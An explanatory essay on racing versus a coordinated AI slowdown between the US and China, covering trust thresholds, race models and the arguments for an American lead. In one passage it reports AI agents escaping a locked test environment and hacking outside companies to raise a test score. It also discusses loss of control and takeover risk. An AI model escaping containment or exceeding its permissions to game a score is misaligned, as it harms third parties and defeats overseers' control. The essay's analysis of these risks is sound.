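# Racing or a coordinated slowdown in AI: when each is the safer strategy, and how trust between rival powers changes the choice

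## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

Governments and companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can deal with rivals in two broad ways. They can race, building as fast as possible to get or stay ahead, or they can seek a coordinated slowdown, an agreement among rivals to limit how fast AI capability grows without stopping its growth. Most of the debate about which is safer concerns the United States and China, along with a handful of American companies with the most capable systems.

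A government that slows down may let a less careful or openly hostile rival reach very powerful AI first, but one that races may end up with AI that nobody controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, describes the same dilemma for a company, in which declining to build the technology may just hand it to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast is reckless.

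*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, contains differing views on whether speed is itself the danger. Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences of doing so get worse as AI gets more capable. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which no state knows what its rivals have, and thinks a faster, more open race might be more stable. Her argument depends on the race being open, but the collection's editors caution that competitive pressure may itself make openness unlikely.

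Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how dangerous each thinks its own AI is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the first label, which is the usual one, to laboratories and countries alike. That label is slightly off. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so even a side that is certain its rival will cooperate has reason to defect. But a government that fears its own AI might well prefer to hold back if it believed its rival would too, since racing alone would still risk loss of control when there was much less need to race. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which both sides like mutual restraint best and each races only because it expects the other to. If a government thinks the danger from its own AI is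 near zero and badly wants to win, trust alone will not bring it to a deal.

### The basic concepts

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several leading companies say they are trying to build it. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s.

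Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. It can happen because developers train a modern system by rewarding the behaviour they like, rather than writing out its aims line by line, and then find out what it has learned. A mild case came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with the same degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic harm.

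AI takeover is the extreme case, in which misaligned AI permanently takes control from humans. Estimates of its likelihood differ enormously, and this causes much of the disagreement over strategy. The MIRI team thinks that building superintelligence soon would lead to loss of control by default, and that human extinction would probably follow. Semafor summarised a January 2026 essay by Amodei as saying that disaster is plausible but not inevitable. President Donald Trump has dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax", Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

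Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. It gets so much attention in this debate because chips are physical and far harder to hide than algorithms or know-how. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which a rival can try to count, withhold or sabotage.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up again. A related term, recursive self-improvement, is used in two ways. Amodei uses it for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which he thinks has already started. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs its successor with no human help, which nobody has shown. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and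 Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that extreme versions of the loop may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

The loop matters to a race because of what it could do to a lead, which is the number of months a follower needs to reach what the leader can do today. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides have been moving at the same pace. The leader's research then doubles in speed for a year and the follower's does not. The leader covers 24 months of ground at the old pace and the follower covers 12, so the lead has grown from six months to eighteen. (If the follower steals the leader's model, or gets the same speed-up shortly afterwards, much of that gain goes away.)

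A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. It is far from settled whether AI could give anyone such a lead. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with a huge AI-driven economic and military advantage could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. The attacker could not rely on destroying the rival's arsenal in one strike, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions and the defender can use decoys or change its methods. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a decisive advantage may still attack to prevent it.

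### Who makes the choice

The United States government can fund a national project, restrict exports, regulate its companies and sign agreements. The Chinese government has similar powers over its own industry, and the United States would still fear losing to China under any agreement that left China out. The leading American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also build large models. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

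Observers disagree about how far apart the two countries are. Axios reported fears among American laboratories and policymakers that Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run) are closing the gap. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced production needs. Because there are so few suppliers, a government with influence over them can slow a rival without acting directly against its laboratories. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). This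 is an advocate's estimate, since he was arguing for withholding chips from China.

A company and a government face different decisions, even when they use the same words to describe them. A company's nearest rivals are usually in its own country. If the leading American laboratory slows down and the second-placed one does not, the United States loses only the first laboratory's lead over the second, while the company may lose its customers and investors. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026, saying that a pause by one laboratory would simply change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Companies also lack a state's power to bind them all. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies can begin without waiting for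 new legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Even if Altman is right, that covers only American companies, and an agreement with China needs the two governments.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In 2026 AI began to do a measurable share of AI research. An early sign came from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had effectively maxed out the test fifteen months later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September that, by Anthropic's measure, its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic borrowed from the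 research group Epoch AI, AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operated without a human. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that Anthropic also estimated that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. Anthropic called this figure conservative because work that served safety and capability equally counted as capability.

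Those are the company's own measurements. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released a partly independent check after eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall judgement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, was that the pace had roughly doubled, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain too. Staff had said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since one person's productivity does not translate directly into a company's pace.

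The doubling may be an overestimate, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Still, METR had access that no outsider had had before, and even the low end of its range is an acceleration.

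Calls to slow down came from the same companies. In June, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 28 July, a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" was published with the signatures of 1,324 AI company employees, according to the software developer and blogger Willison. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

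Amodei went further on 12 September, saying that the industry must slow the pace of improvement, though he still wanted models to keep advancing. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, moves on to limits that companies in democracies agree among themselves, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman, whose company had already paused some training for about two weeks, agreed with the aim, as did Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Trump rejected new rules. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* pointed out that Anthropic kept accelerating its own AI development during the months when its chief executive was calling for a slowdown and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics such as the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. The record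 also fits a simpler reading, that a company that wants everyone to slow down will keep going until the others agree.

### Five strategies

Most proposals come down to one of these, or to a sequence of them:

- Race: build the most powerful AI as fast as possible, and use it to stay ahead of the rival.
- Spend a lead: get ahead, then slow down for safety work for as long as the margin over the rival allows.
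- Deter or disrupt the rival: hold back its progress without its consent, by denying it chips or by threatening or carrying out sabotage.
- Agree on a verified slowdown: let AI capability keep growing on both sides, within limits that each side can check.
- Agree on a halt: stop advancing AI capability until a stated condition is met, such as well-founded confidence that work can resume without catastrophe.

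The MIRI team compared a race led by the US government, a continuation of today's lightly regulated competition, mutual threats of sabotage, and a halt. It rated the risk of losing control as high in the government-led race and the lightly regulated competition, medium under threats of sabotage, and low under a halt. It rated the risk of war as high in the government-led race and under threats of sabotage. These judgements follow quite directly from the team's belief that superintelligence built soon would probably escape control. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rate the options differently. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI forecasts, prefers the verified slowdown and, according to Axios' *First look*, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040.

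A government can also use these strategies in sequence. It can lengthen its lead with chip restrictions and later use that time for safety work. It may also race for a while in the hope of bargaining from a stronger position, but its rival may see only the racing and not the intention to bargain.

### What the choice depends on

The first difficulty for any deal is detecting violations. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are often functionally identical, and to tell them apart an inspector must look deep into a state's military and commercial secrets. The MIRI team is more hopeful about detection for as long as leading models need many thousands of chips. But when Anthropic invited METR's evaluators in and showed them a great deal, both they and Anthropic's own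 researchers remained unsure how to interpret much of it. Inspectors from a rival state would presumably get less help.

A deal must also be durable, meaning that each government expects it to outlast changes of leadership and the temptation to leave openly once leaving looks advantageous. How long it has to last depends on what the extra time is for, and supporters of slowing down disagree widely about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. The MIRI team thinks the necessary understanding could take decades of research. If Amodei is right, a country with a comfortable lead might be able to slow down for long enough without an agreement. No plausible lead lasts for decades, so a slowdown as long as the MIRI team's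 estimate would practically require one.

Trust is the probability that one side assigns to the other keeping an agreement. Verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is complying, can raise trust because a rival that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. But the rivals must first agree to inspections, and the early signs were poor. According to Alberto, Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

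## How much trust a deal needs: the decision in numbers

Those early reactions suggest little trust on either side, but some deals don't need much. A government that expects a race to end badly can accept a fair chance that its rival will cheat, while one that expects to win safely will want to be almost sure that its rival will comply before it slows down. A simple two-player game gives a rough estimate of how much trust each government needs.

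### The payoff table

Each government either keeps an agreement to go slowly or races. The four possible outcomes are scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), according to how much one government values each.

| | Rival keeps the deal | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps the deal | C: a kept deal | S: only the rival cheats |
| Government races | T: the government cheats undetected | N: an open race |

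N is higher than S in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because nobody wants to be the only one holding back. But T is higher than C in a prisoner's dilemma and lower than C in a stag hunt.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the stag hunt a trust dilemma and cite the political scientist Robert Jervis. His 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* explained how states that only want to be safe can still end up in an arms race. One state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the weapons are only for protection, so it arms too, and both end up less safe. Jervis thought restraint more likely when a kept deal is worth more (C), when a broken one does less harm to the honest side (S), when there is less to gain from cheating (T), when an open race looks worse (N), and when each side expects the other to cooperate (trust).

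### The trust threshold

Let p be the government's trust that the rival will keep the deal. Keeping the deal is then worth pC + (1 − p)S on average. If the government refuses the deal and races openly, the rival will race as well, which is worth N. Keeping the deal wins when

p > (N − S) / (C − S)

The top of the fraction is what the government loses if the rival cheats, compared with an open race. The bottom is the difference between the government's outcome when the rival is honest and its outcome when the rival cheats.

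In this invented example, a fearful government values a kept deal at 80, an open race at 30 and a deal that only the rival breaks at 10. It prefers the deal if it thinks the rival is more than 20/70, or 29%, likely to comply. A confident government also values a kept deal at 80, but it thinks racing is fairly safe (N = 60) and that a world in which the rival wins is worthless (S = 0), so its threshold is 75%. If both governments read the same intelligence and agreed that the rival was 50% likely to comply, the fearful one would choose the deal and the confident one would race.

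The threshold also depends on C, the value of a kept deal. If the fearful government thinks it would waste most of the extra time, and so values a kept deal at only 40, its threshold rises to 67%. If a kept deal is worth less than an open race, no amount of trust makes the deal the better choice.

### What detection does to both sides

Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheat in time for the honest side to respond. Whether real inspectors could do that well is a separate question. The fearful government could then join an open race late, a fallback worth perhaps 25 rather than 30 because it has lost some ground. Its average result against a cheating rival, S, rises from 10 to 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22, and the trust it needs falls from 29% to 14%. For the confident government, with a fallback worth 50, S rises from 0 to 40 and the trust it needs falls from 75% to 50%. If the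 inspectors raise the alarm only when the rival is too far ahead to catch, the fallback is worth no more than S was without inspections, and detection doesn't reduce the trust either government needs.

Inspections also change what the rival stands to gain by cheating. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch it, and suppose that a caught cheat ends up in an open race. On the rival's own values, cheating is worth (1 − d)T + dN, so it stops paying when

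d > (T − C) / (T − N)

A rival that fears the race almost as much as it likes winning (T = 90, C = 80, N = 30) will keep the deal if its chance of getting caught cheating is at least 17%. For an ambitious rival, which thinks a kept deal is barely better than an open race (T = 90, C = 60, N = 55), the chance must be at least 86%. Both figures should be a little higher if a cheat keeps some of its head start after it is caught. If getting caught leaves the ambitious rival with 58 rather than 55, the minimum rises to 94%.

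With T at 90 and C at 80, even the fearful rival begins in a prisoner's dilemma. An 80% chance of detection cuts the average value of cheating from 90 to 42, well below 80, so inspections have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The same goes for the fearful government if it is tempted to cheat too. Its proper comparison is then between keeping the deal and secretly breaking it, and keeping wins when

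p > (N − S) / [(N − S) + (C − T)]

Without inspections, T exceeds C and no level of trust is enough. With inspections, using the adjusted values of 22 for S and 42 for T, the trust threshold is 17%, close to the 14% a power needs to prefer the deal to an open race.

At 80% detection the ambitious rival still cheats, because cheating is worth 62 to it and honesty 60. Whether the fearful government should trust the rival therefore depends on which kind of rival it thinks it faces. With these invented numbers, it should sign if there is at least a one-in-six chance that the rival is also fearful. This assumes that a fearful rival will keep the deal, but that rival is making the same calculation and will race if it thinks the government is ambitious. So each side has to believe that the other fears the race, and that the other believes the same about it.

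### How dangerous an open race gets

N, the value of an open race, depends on how much safety each side gives up to win. Much of the formal work on this starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to everyone else, so at the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

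When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's lead and the enmity between the teams determine how careful it can be. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety level below the leader's by the size of the lead. Its expected payoff is then its AI's chance of working, which equals the leader's safety level minus the lead. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is the leader's safety level multiplied by (1 − enmity). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if the leader's safety level is at most the lead divided by the enmity. Between bitter enemies, with an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

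The paper's formulas also give an average risk before anyone's capability is settled. The table shows this risk as a percentage for a few cases. A higher maximum capability makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
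| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |

The results are informative about the direction of each effect, though the zeros shouldn't be taken literally. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, and lower enmity always makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but a team with no idea of its position can't.

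In this model, the side with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager keep most of the set-up but add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). A parameter they call decisiveness controls how reliably a better score wins. With a decisiveness of 6, a side whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and with a decisiveness of 50 it wins more than 99% of the time. Over most of the range they studied, more decisive races are more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

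Luck also changes how information affects safety. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. This partly supports Sarah Kreps's preference for an open race, but only where a small lead does not settle the outcome. Inspections could therefore add risk. Visits that confirm each side is complying may also reveal that the two are level, and if the deal then collapses, they will race harder than if they had not known.

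The historical cases in the paper fit this pattern. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. Moscow boasted about its long-range missiles but revealed little about them. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they are a weak test of the pattern.

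*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a population of developers who copy whichever strategy is doing well. Suppose that skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and that a very large prize is close. If skipping it carries less than a 33% risk of disaster, the group does best when everyone skips it. If the risk is above 78%, caution spreads without any rules. Between those levels, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but skipping safety work spreads anyway. With more than two developers in the race, this middle range extends above 78%, because it is more likely that at least one of them skips safety work and wins.

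### What changes when states can hold back

In the models above, a team can choose to be more careful, but rivals cannot sign an agreement. Katzke and Futerman do consider an agreement, and they argue for it from the assumptions of people who want to race. These are that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival has good reason to attack the project or steal its results before it finishes. An AI able to defeat any army would also be disastrous if it escaped control, and it would probably have improved too fast for control methods to keep up. Even if control held, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

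All of this lowers N, which lowers the trust threshold. In their illustrative payoffs, joint restraint is worth 10, an open race is worth 1, and keeping a deal that the rival breaks is worth 0, so the threshold is 10%. (Their table works only if it lists the column player's payoff first. If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, holding back would be best whatever the rival did.) They conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

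Another example in the same paper favors building. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would be the better choice only if the chance of China building fell below 10%, which is a trust threshold of 90%. The example leaves out war and the seizure of power at home, so the paper's case for imperfect verification depends on those dangers being large or on the chance of losing control being much higher than 10%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

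They also suggest that two governments might trust each other enough if each showed that it was rational. That seems insufficient, because in a trust dilemma a government that expects its rival to race is rational to race too. Two perfectly rational governments can therefore still end up in a race that ruins both.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate how bad losing control must be before a selfish government prefers to pause. Two states each choose to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the team bases on expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. In a catastrophe, both states lose L. (The paper's symbol is C, which here already stands for a kept deal.) The paper calls the policy a moratorium, but pausing in the model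 means taking every precaution and one side still wins, so it is closer to a coordinated slowdown than to a halt.

According to the formulas, evenly matched states that face little technological uncertainty both race when L is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each prefers to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races. The lower threshold roughly halves if the winner's advantage shrinks by 30%, or if technological uncertainty doubles. It rises to about 2.9 if racing carries a 5% risk rather than 15%.

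Suppose L is 2, so that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. A state then needs about 33% trust to prefer a joint pause to an open race. But the model has no inspectors, so a state may be able to race unnoticed while its rival pauses. Doing so is worth 0.45 (T), nearly as much as the 0.50 from a joint pause (C), so a state with that option needs about 79% trust to stay honest. Even when cheating on an honest rival leaves a state worse off than pausing with it, a small gap between C and T can make a deal fragile.

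The important change from Armstrong and colleagues' model is that a state can lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning, which makes a catastrophe far worse than even total defeat. In the older model, a catastrophe and a defeat by the bitterest enemy were both worth 0. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the team's essay for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains that a nuclear warhead mainly threatens the enemy, but an uncontrolled superintelligence also threatens its maker. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

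*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is an unreviewed preprint, and its evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is weaker than its mathematics. That evidence is mainly open letters, American opinion polls, and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. The paper concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more gain than loss from racing.

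### When the race is close

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that this was a reason to cooperate, though many people in Washington concluded that the United States had to race harder. The paper describes a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent at the starting line, might sensibly run. If both start level and can agree to call the race off, they should.

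An invented example shows how this works through N. A race carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, worth 0. Winning safely is worth 100 and losing safely 10. For a government with an 80% chance of winning, the race is worth about 66, and for one with an even chance it is worth 44. If a kept deal is worth 70 and a deal that only the rival breaks is worth 10, the necessary trust falls from 93% to 57% as the lead disappears. If the closer race also leads both sides to cut more corners, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 40%, the race is worth 33 and the threshold falls to 38%. (A leader would also lose less than a level rival if the other side cheated, which narrows the difference somewhat.)

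Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has momentum, meaning each extra step ahead is worth more than the last. They accept that this may be true and that it gives a country already in front a reason to press on. But they reply that near a tie, the first steps are worth the least and the rival can match them. This reply is weaker if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow by itself. The first step would be worth having for the later ones it makes possible, even if it brought little immediate advantage.

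A close race also makes cheating more tempting, because a small secret effort might be enough to win. In the example with N at 33 and C at 70, raising T from 75 to 90 raises the necessary detection rate from 12% to 35%. A government in a close race therefore needs less trust to sign a deal but better inspections afterwards.

The formal models disagree about what a large lead does. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead lets the leader be safer. In a student draft that extends that model, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that a long enough lead lets the leader choose the level of safety that is best for everyone. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high, according to the summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

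In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is the obstacle to a joint pause, because a long lead makes the leader more willing to slow down but gives the laggard less reason to join. Suppose again that L is 2, and measure the lead on a scale where dropping precautions gains 0.15. With no lead, a joint pause is possible if there is enough trust. With a lead of 0.1, the laggard races even if the leader pauses, so the leader races too. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard still races. One remedy is to make the deal worth more to the laggard. In *The IAEA Solution*, another model of technology competition, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

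### What the numbers leave out

All these calculations treat a country as one person with settled values. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real policy comes out of domestic contests, and that an American president faces an election every four years. A president who expects to leave office before a slowdown pays off might value a kept deal at 50, while the country as a whole would value it at 80. With N at 30 and S at 10, this difference alone raises the threshold from 29% to 50%.

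Most of the models also have only two players. Suppose a deal works only if five other parties all keep it, and each is 90% likely to do so, independently. The chance that all five comply is 59%, which is enough for the fearful government in the earlier example but not for the confident one. Most of the models also don't unfold over time. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, is a partial exception. Roussel and colleagues describe its model as including the returns that AI earns along the way and differing beliefs about when it will arrive. In the one-round games, p has to be the probability that the rival complies for the whole life of the deal, so it must account for the chance that a later government walks out.

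The most serious omission is probably unequal belief about the danger. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same L and leave differing beliefs for later work. But one government may fear loss of control while the other does not, and a deal has to clear both governments' trust thresholds. If one needs 29% trust and the other 75%, the fearful government's willingness to sign does not help much, because the confident one will stay out or look for ways to cheat. More trust could bring the confident government in, but evidence about the danger might do as much. If it came to think an open race was as bad as the fearful government does, and its other estimates stayed the same, its N would fall from 60 to 30 and its threshold from 75% to 38%.

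## The case for racing to stay ahead

A government that fears its own AI may still race if it thinks its rival would almost certainly break a deal and that defeat would be terrible. Two influential advocates of an American lead reason roughly this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amodei has made a more qualified version of it since that year.

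The argument has four premises. First, someone will build powerful AI. Second, whoever builds it first will gain lasting power. Third, an authoritarian rival would use that power worse, or would build the AI less carefully. Fourth, the rival would not keep an agreement to go slowly. If all four are true, the more careful side has to build it first.

### The premises

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei bases the first premise on the simplicity of the recipe for powerful AI. He argues that if one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable", and eight months later he asked the industry to slow down. But his reasons mostly show that one side achieves little by stopping alone. Whether two countries could stop together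 depends on the fourth premise, so the first adds less to the argument than it seems to.

Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated researchers would get through decades of weapons development in that time. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI is rapidly improving itself.

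Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. This is speculation about weapons that don't exist, and, as James Fearon points out, no attacker can rehearse such a strike. Amodei, more cautiously, isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would fail but is unwilling to rely on it.

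The second premise also holds only if small leads matter. A commenter on the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that the choice is usually between China getting powerful AI 6 to 12 months after the United States and getting it 3 to 6 months after, rather than between Chinese and American AI.

On the third premise, both men fear a dictatorship that no longer depends on human soldiers and police, who might refuse orders or join a revolt. Amodei also fears that democracies will turn the same tools on their own citizens, and ranks them second on his list of worries, after the Chinese Communist Party. The evidence that China would be less careful is more concrete. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards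 and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That finding is about misuse and doesn't show which country would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner supports the fourth premise with an argument about stability. He points out that when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. If both had cut to zero, the first to build a few would have dominated. He thinks AI is like the second case, because a small lead could grow into an overwhelming one. He adds that governments worried enough about AI to sign a treaty would also understand how much they could gain by breaking it. Both points are weaker if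 the other side would notice the cheating in time to respond.

### Racing to win, and racing to be able to slow down

People want a lead for two reasons. Some only want to win, so for them more speed is always better. Others want a lead long enough to let them stop and do safety work at the critical moment, so more speed helps them only if it lengthens the lead.

Trump's stated reasons for refusing restraints are that the danger is a hoax and that whoever wins AI wins. If he is right, restraint has no purpose. His administration's AI Action Plan also promotes exports of American AI technology, which Anthropic describes as a way to gain a strategic advantage from its worldwide use. The White House has accepted some limits, however. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report from the research firm Rhodium Group, the arrival of AI with powerful hacking abilities forced a hands-off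 administration to start deciding which trusted partners could use it.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to have a lead long enough to leave time for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks the country may have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large part of its compute to safety research. It could do either with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. In January 2026, Amodei proposed denying chips to autocracies for a few years and using the time gained to build more carefully. His plan would lengthen the lead by slowing rivals, without requiring the United States to go any faster.

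Both men also want the lead to end in a bargain. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use military superiority as pressure and offer a share of AI's benefits as a reward. More countries would join over time, until the isolated adversaries were better off accepting the same terms than competing. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quotes this plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack it.

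Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American lead is clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He expects China to accept because it would have no better option. But China would have to believe that the United States would keep its promises once it no longer needed anyone's consent. China could also resort to sabotage until it had lost, and would be most tempted to do so when an American victory looked certain but was not yet complete. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and hopes that an early enough offer would avert it.

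### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wrote its 2028 paper to persuade the American government to build such a lead. In the paper's first scenario, the government tightens its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the gap still growing. Democracies use this lead to write the rules, strengthen their computer networks and sell AI to most of the world, and the United States has more leverage when it negotiates with Beijing.

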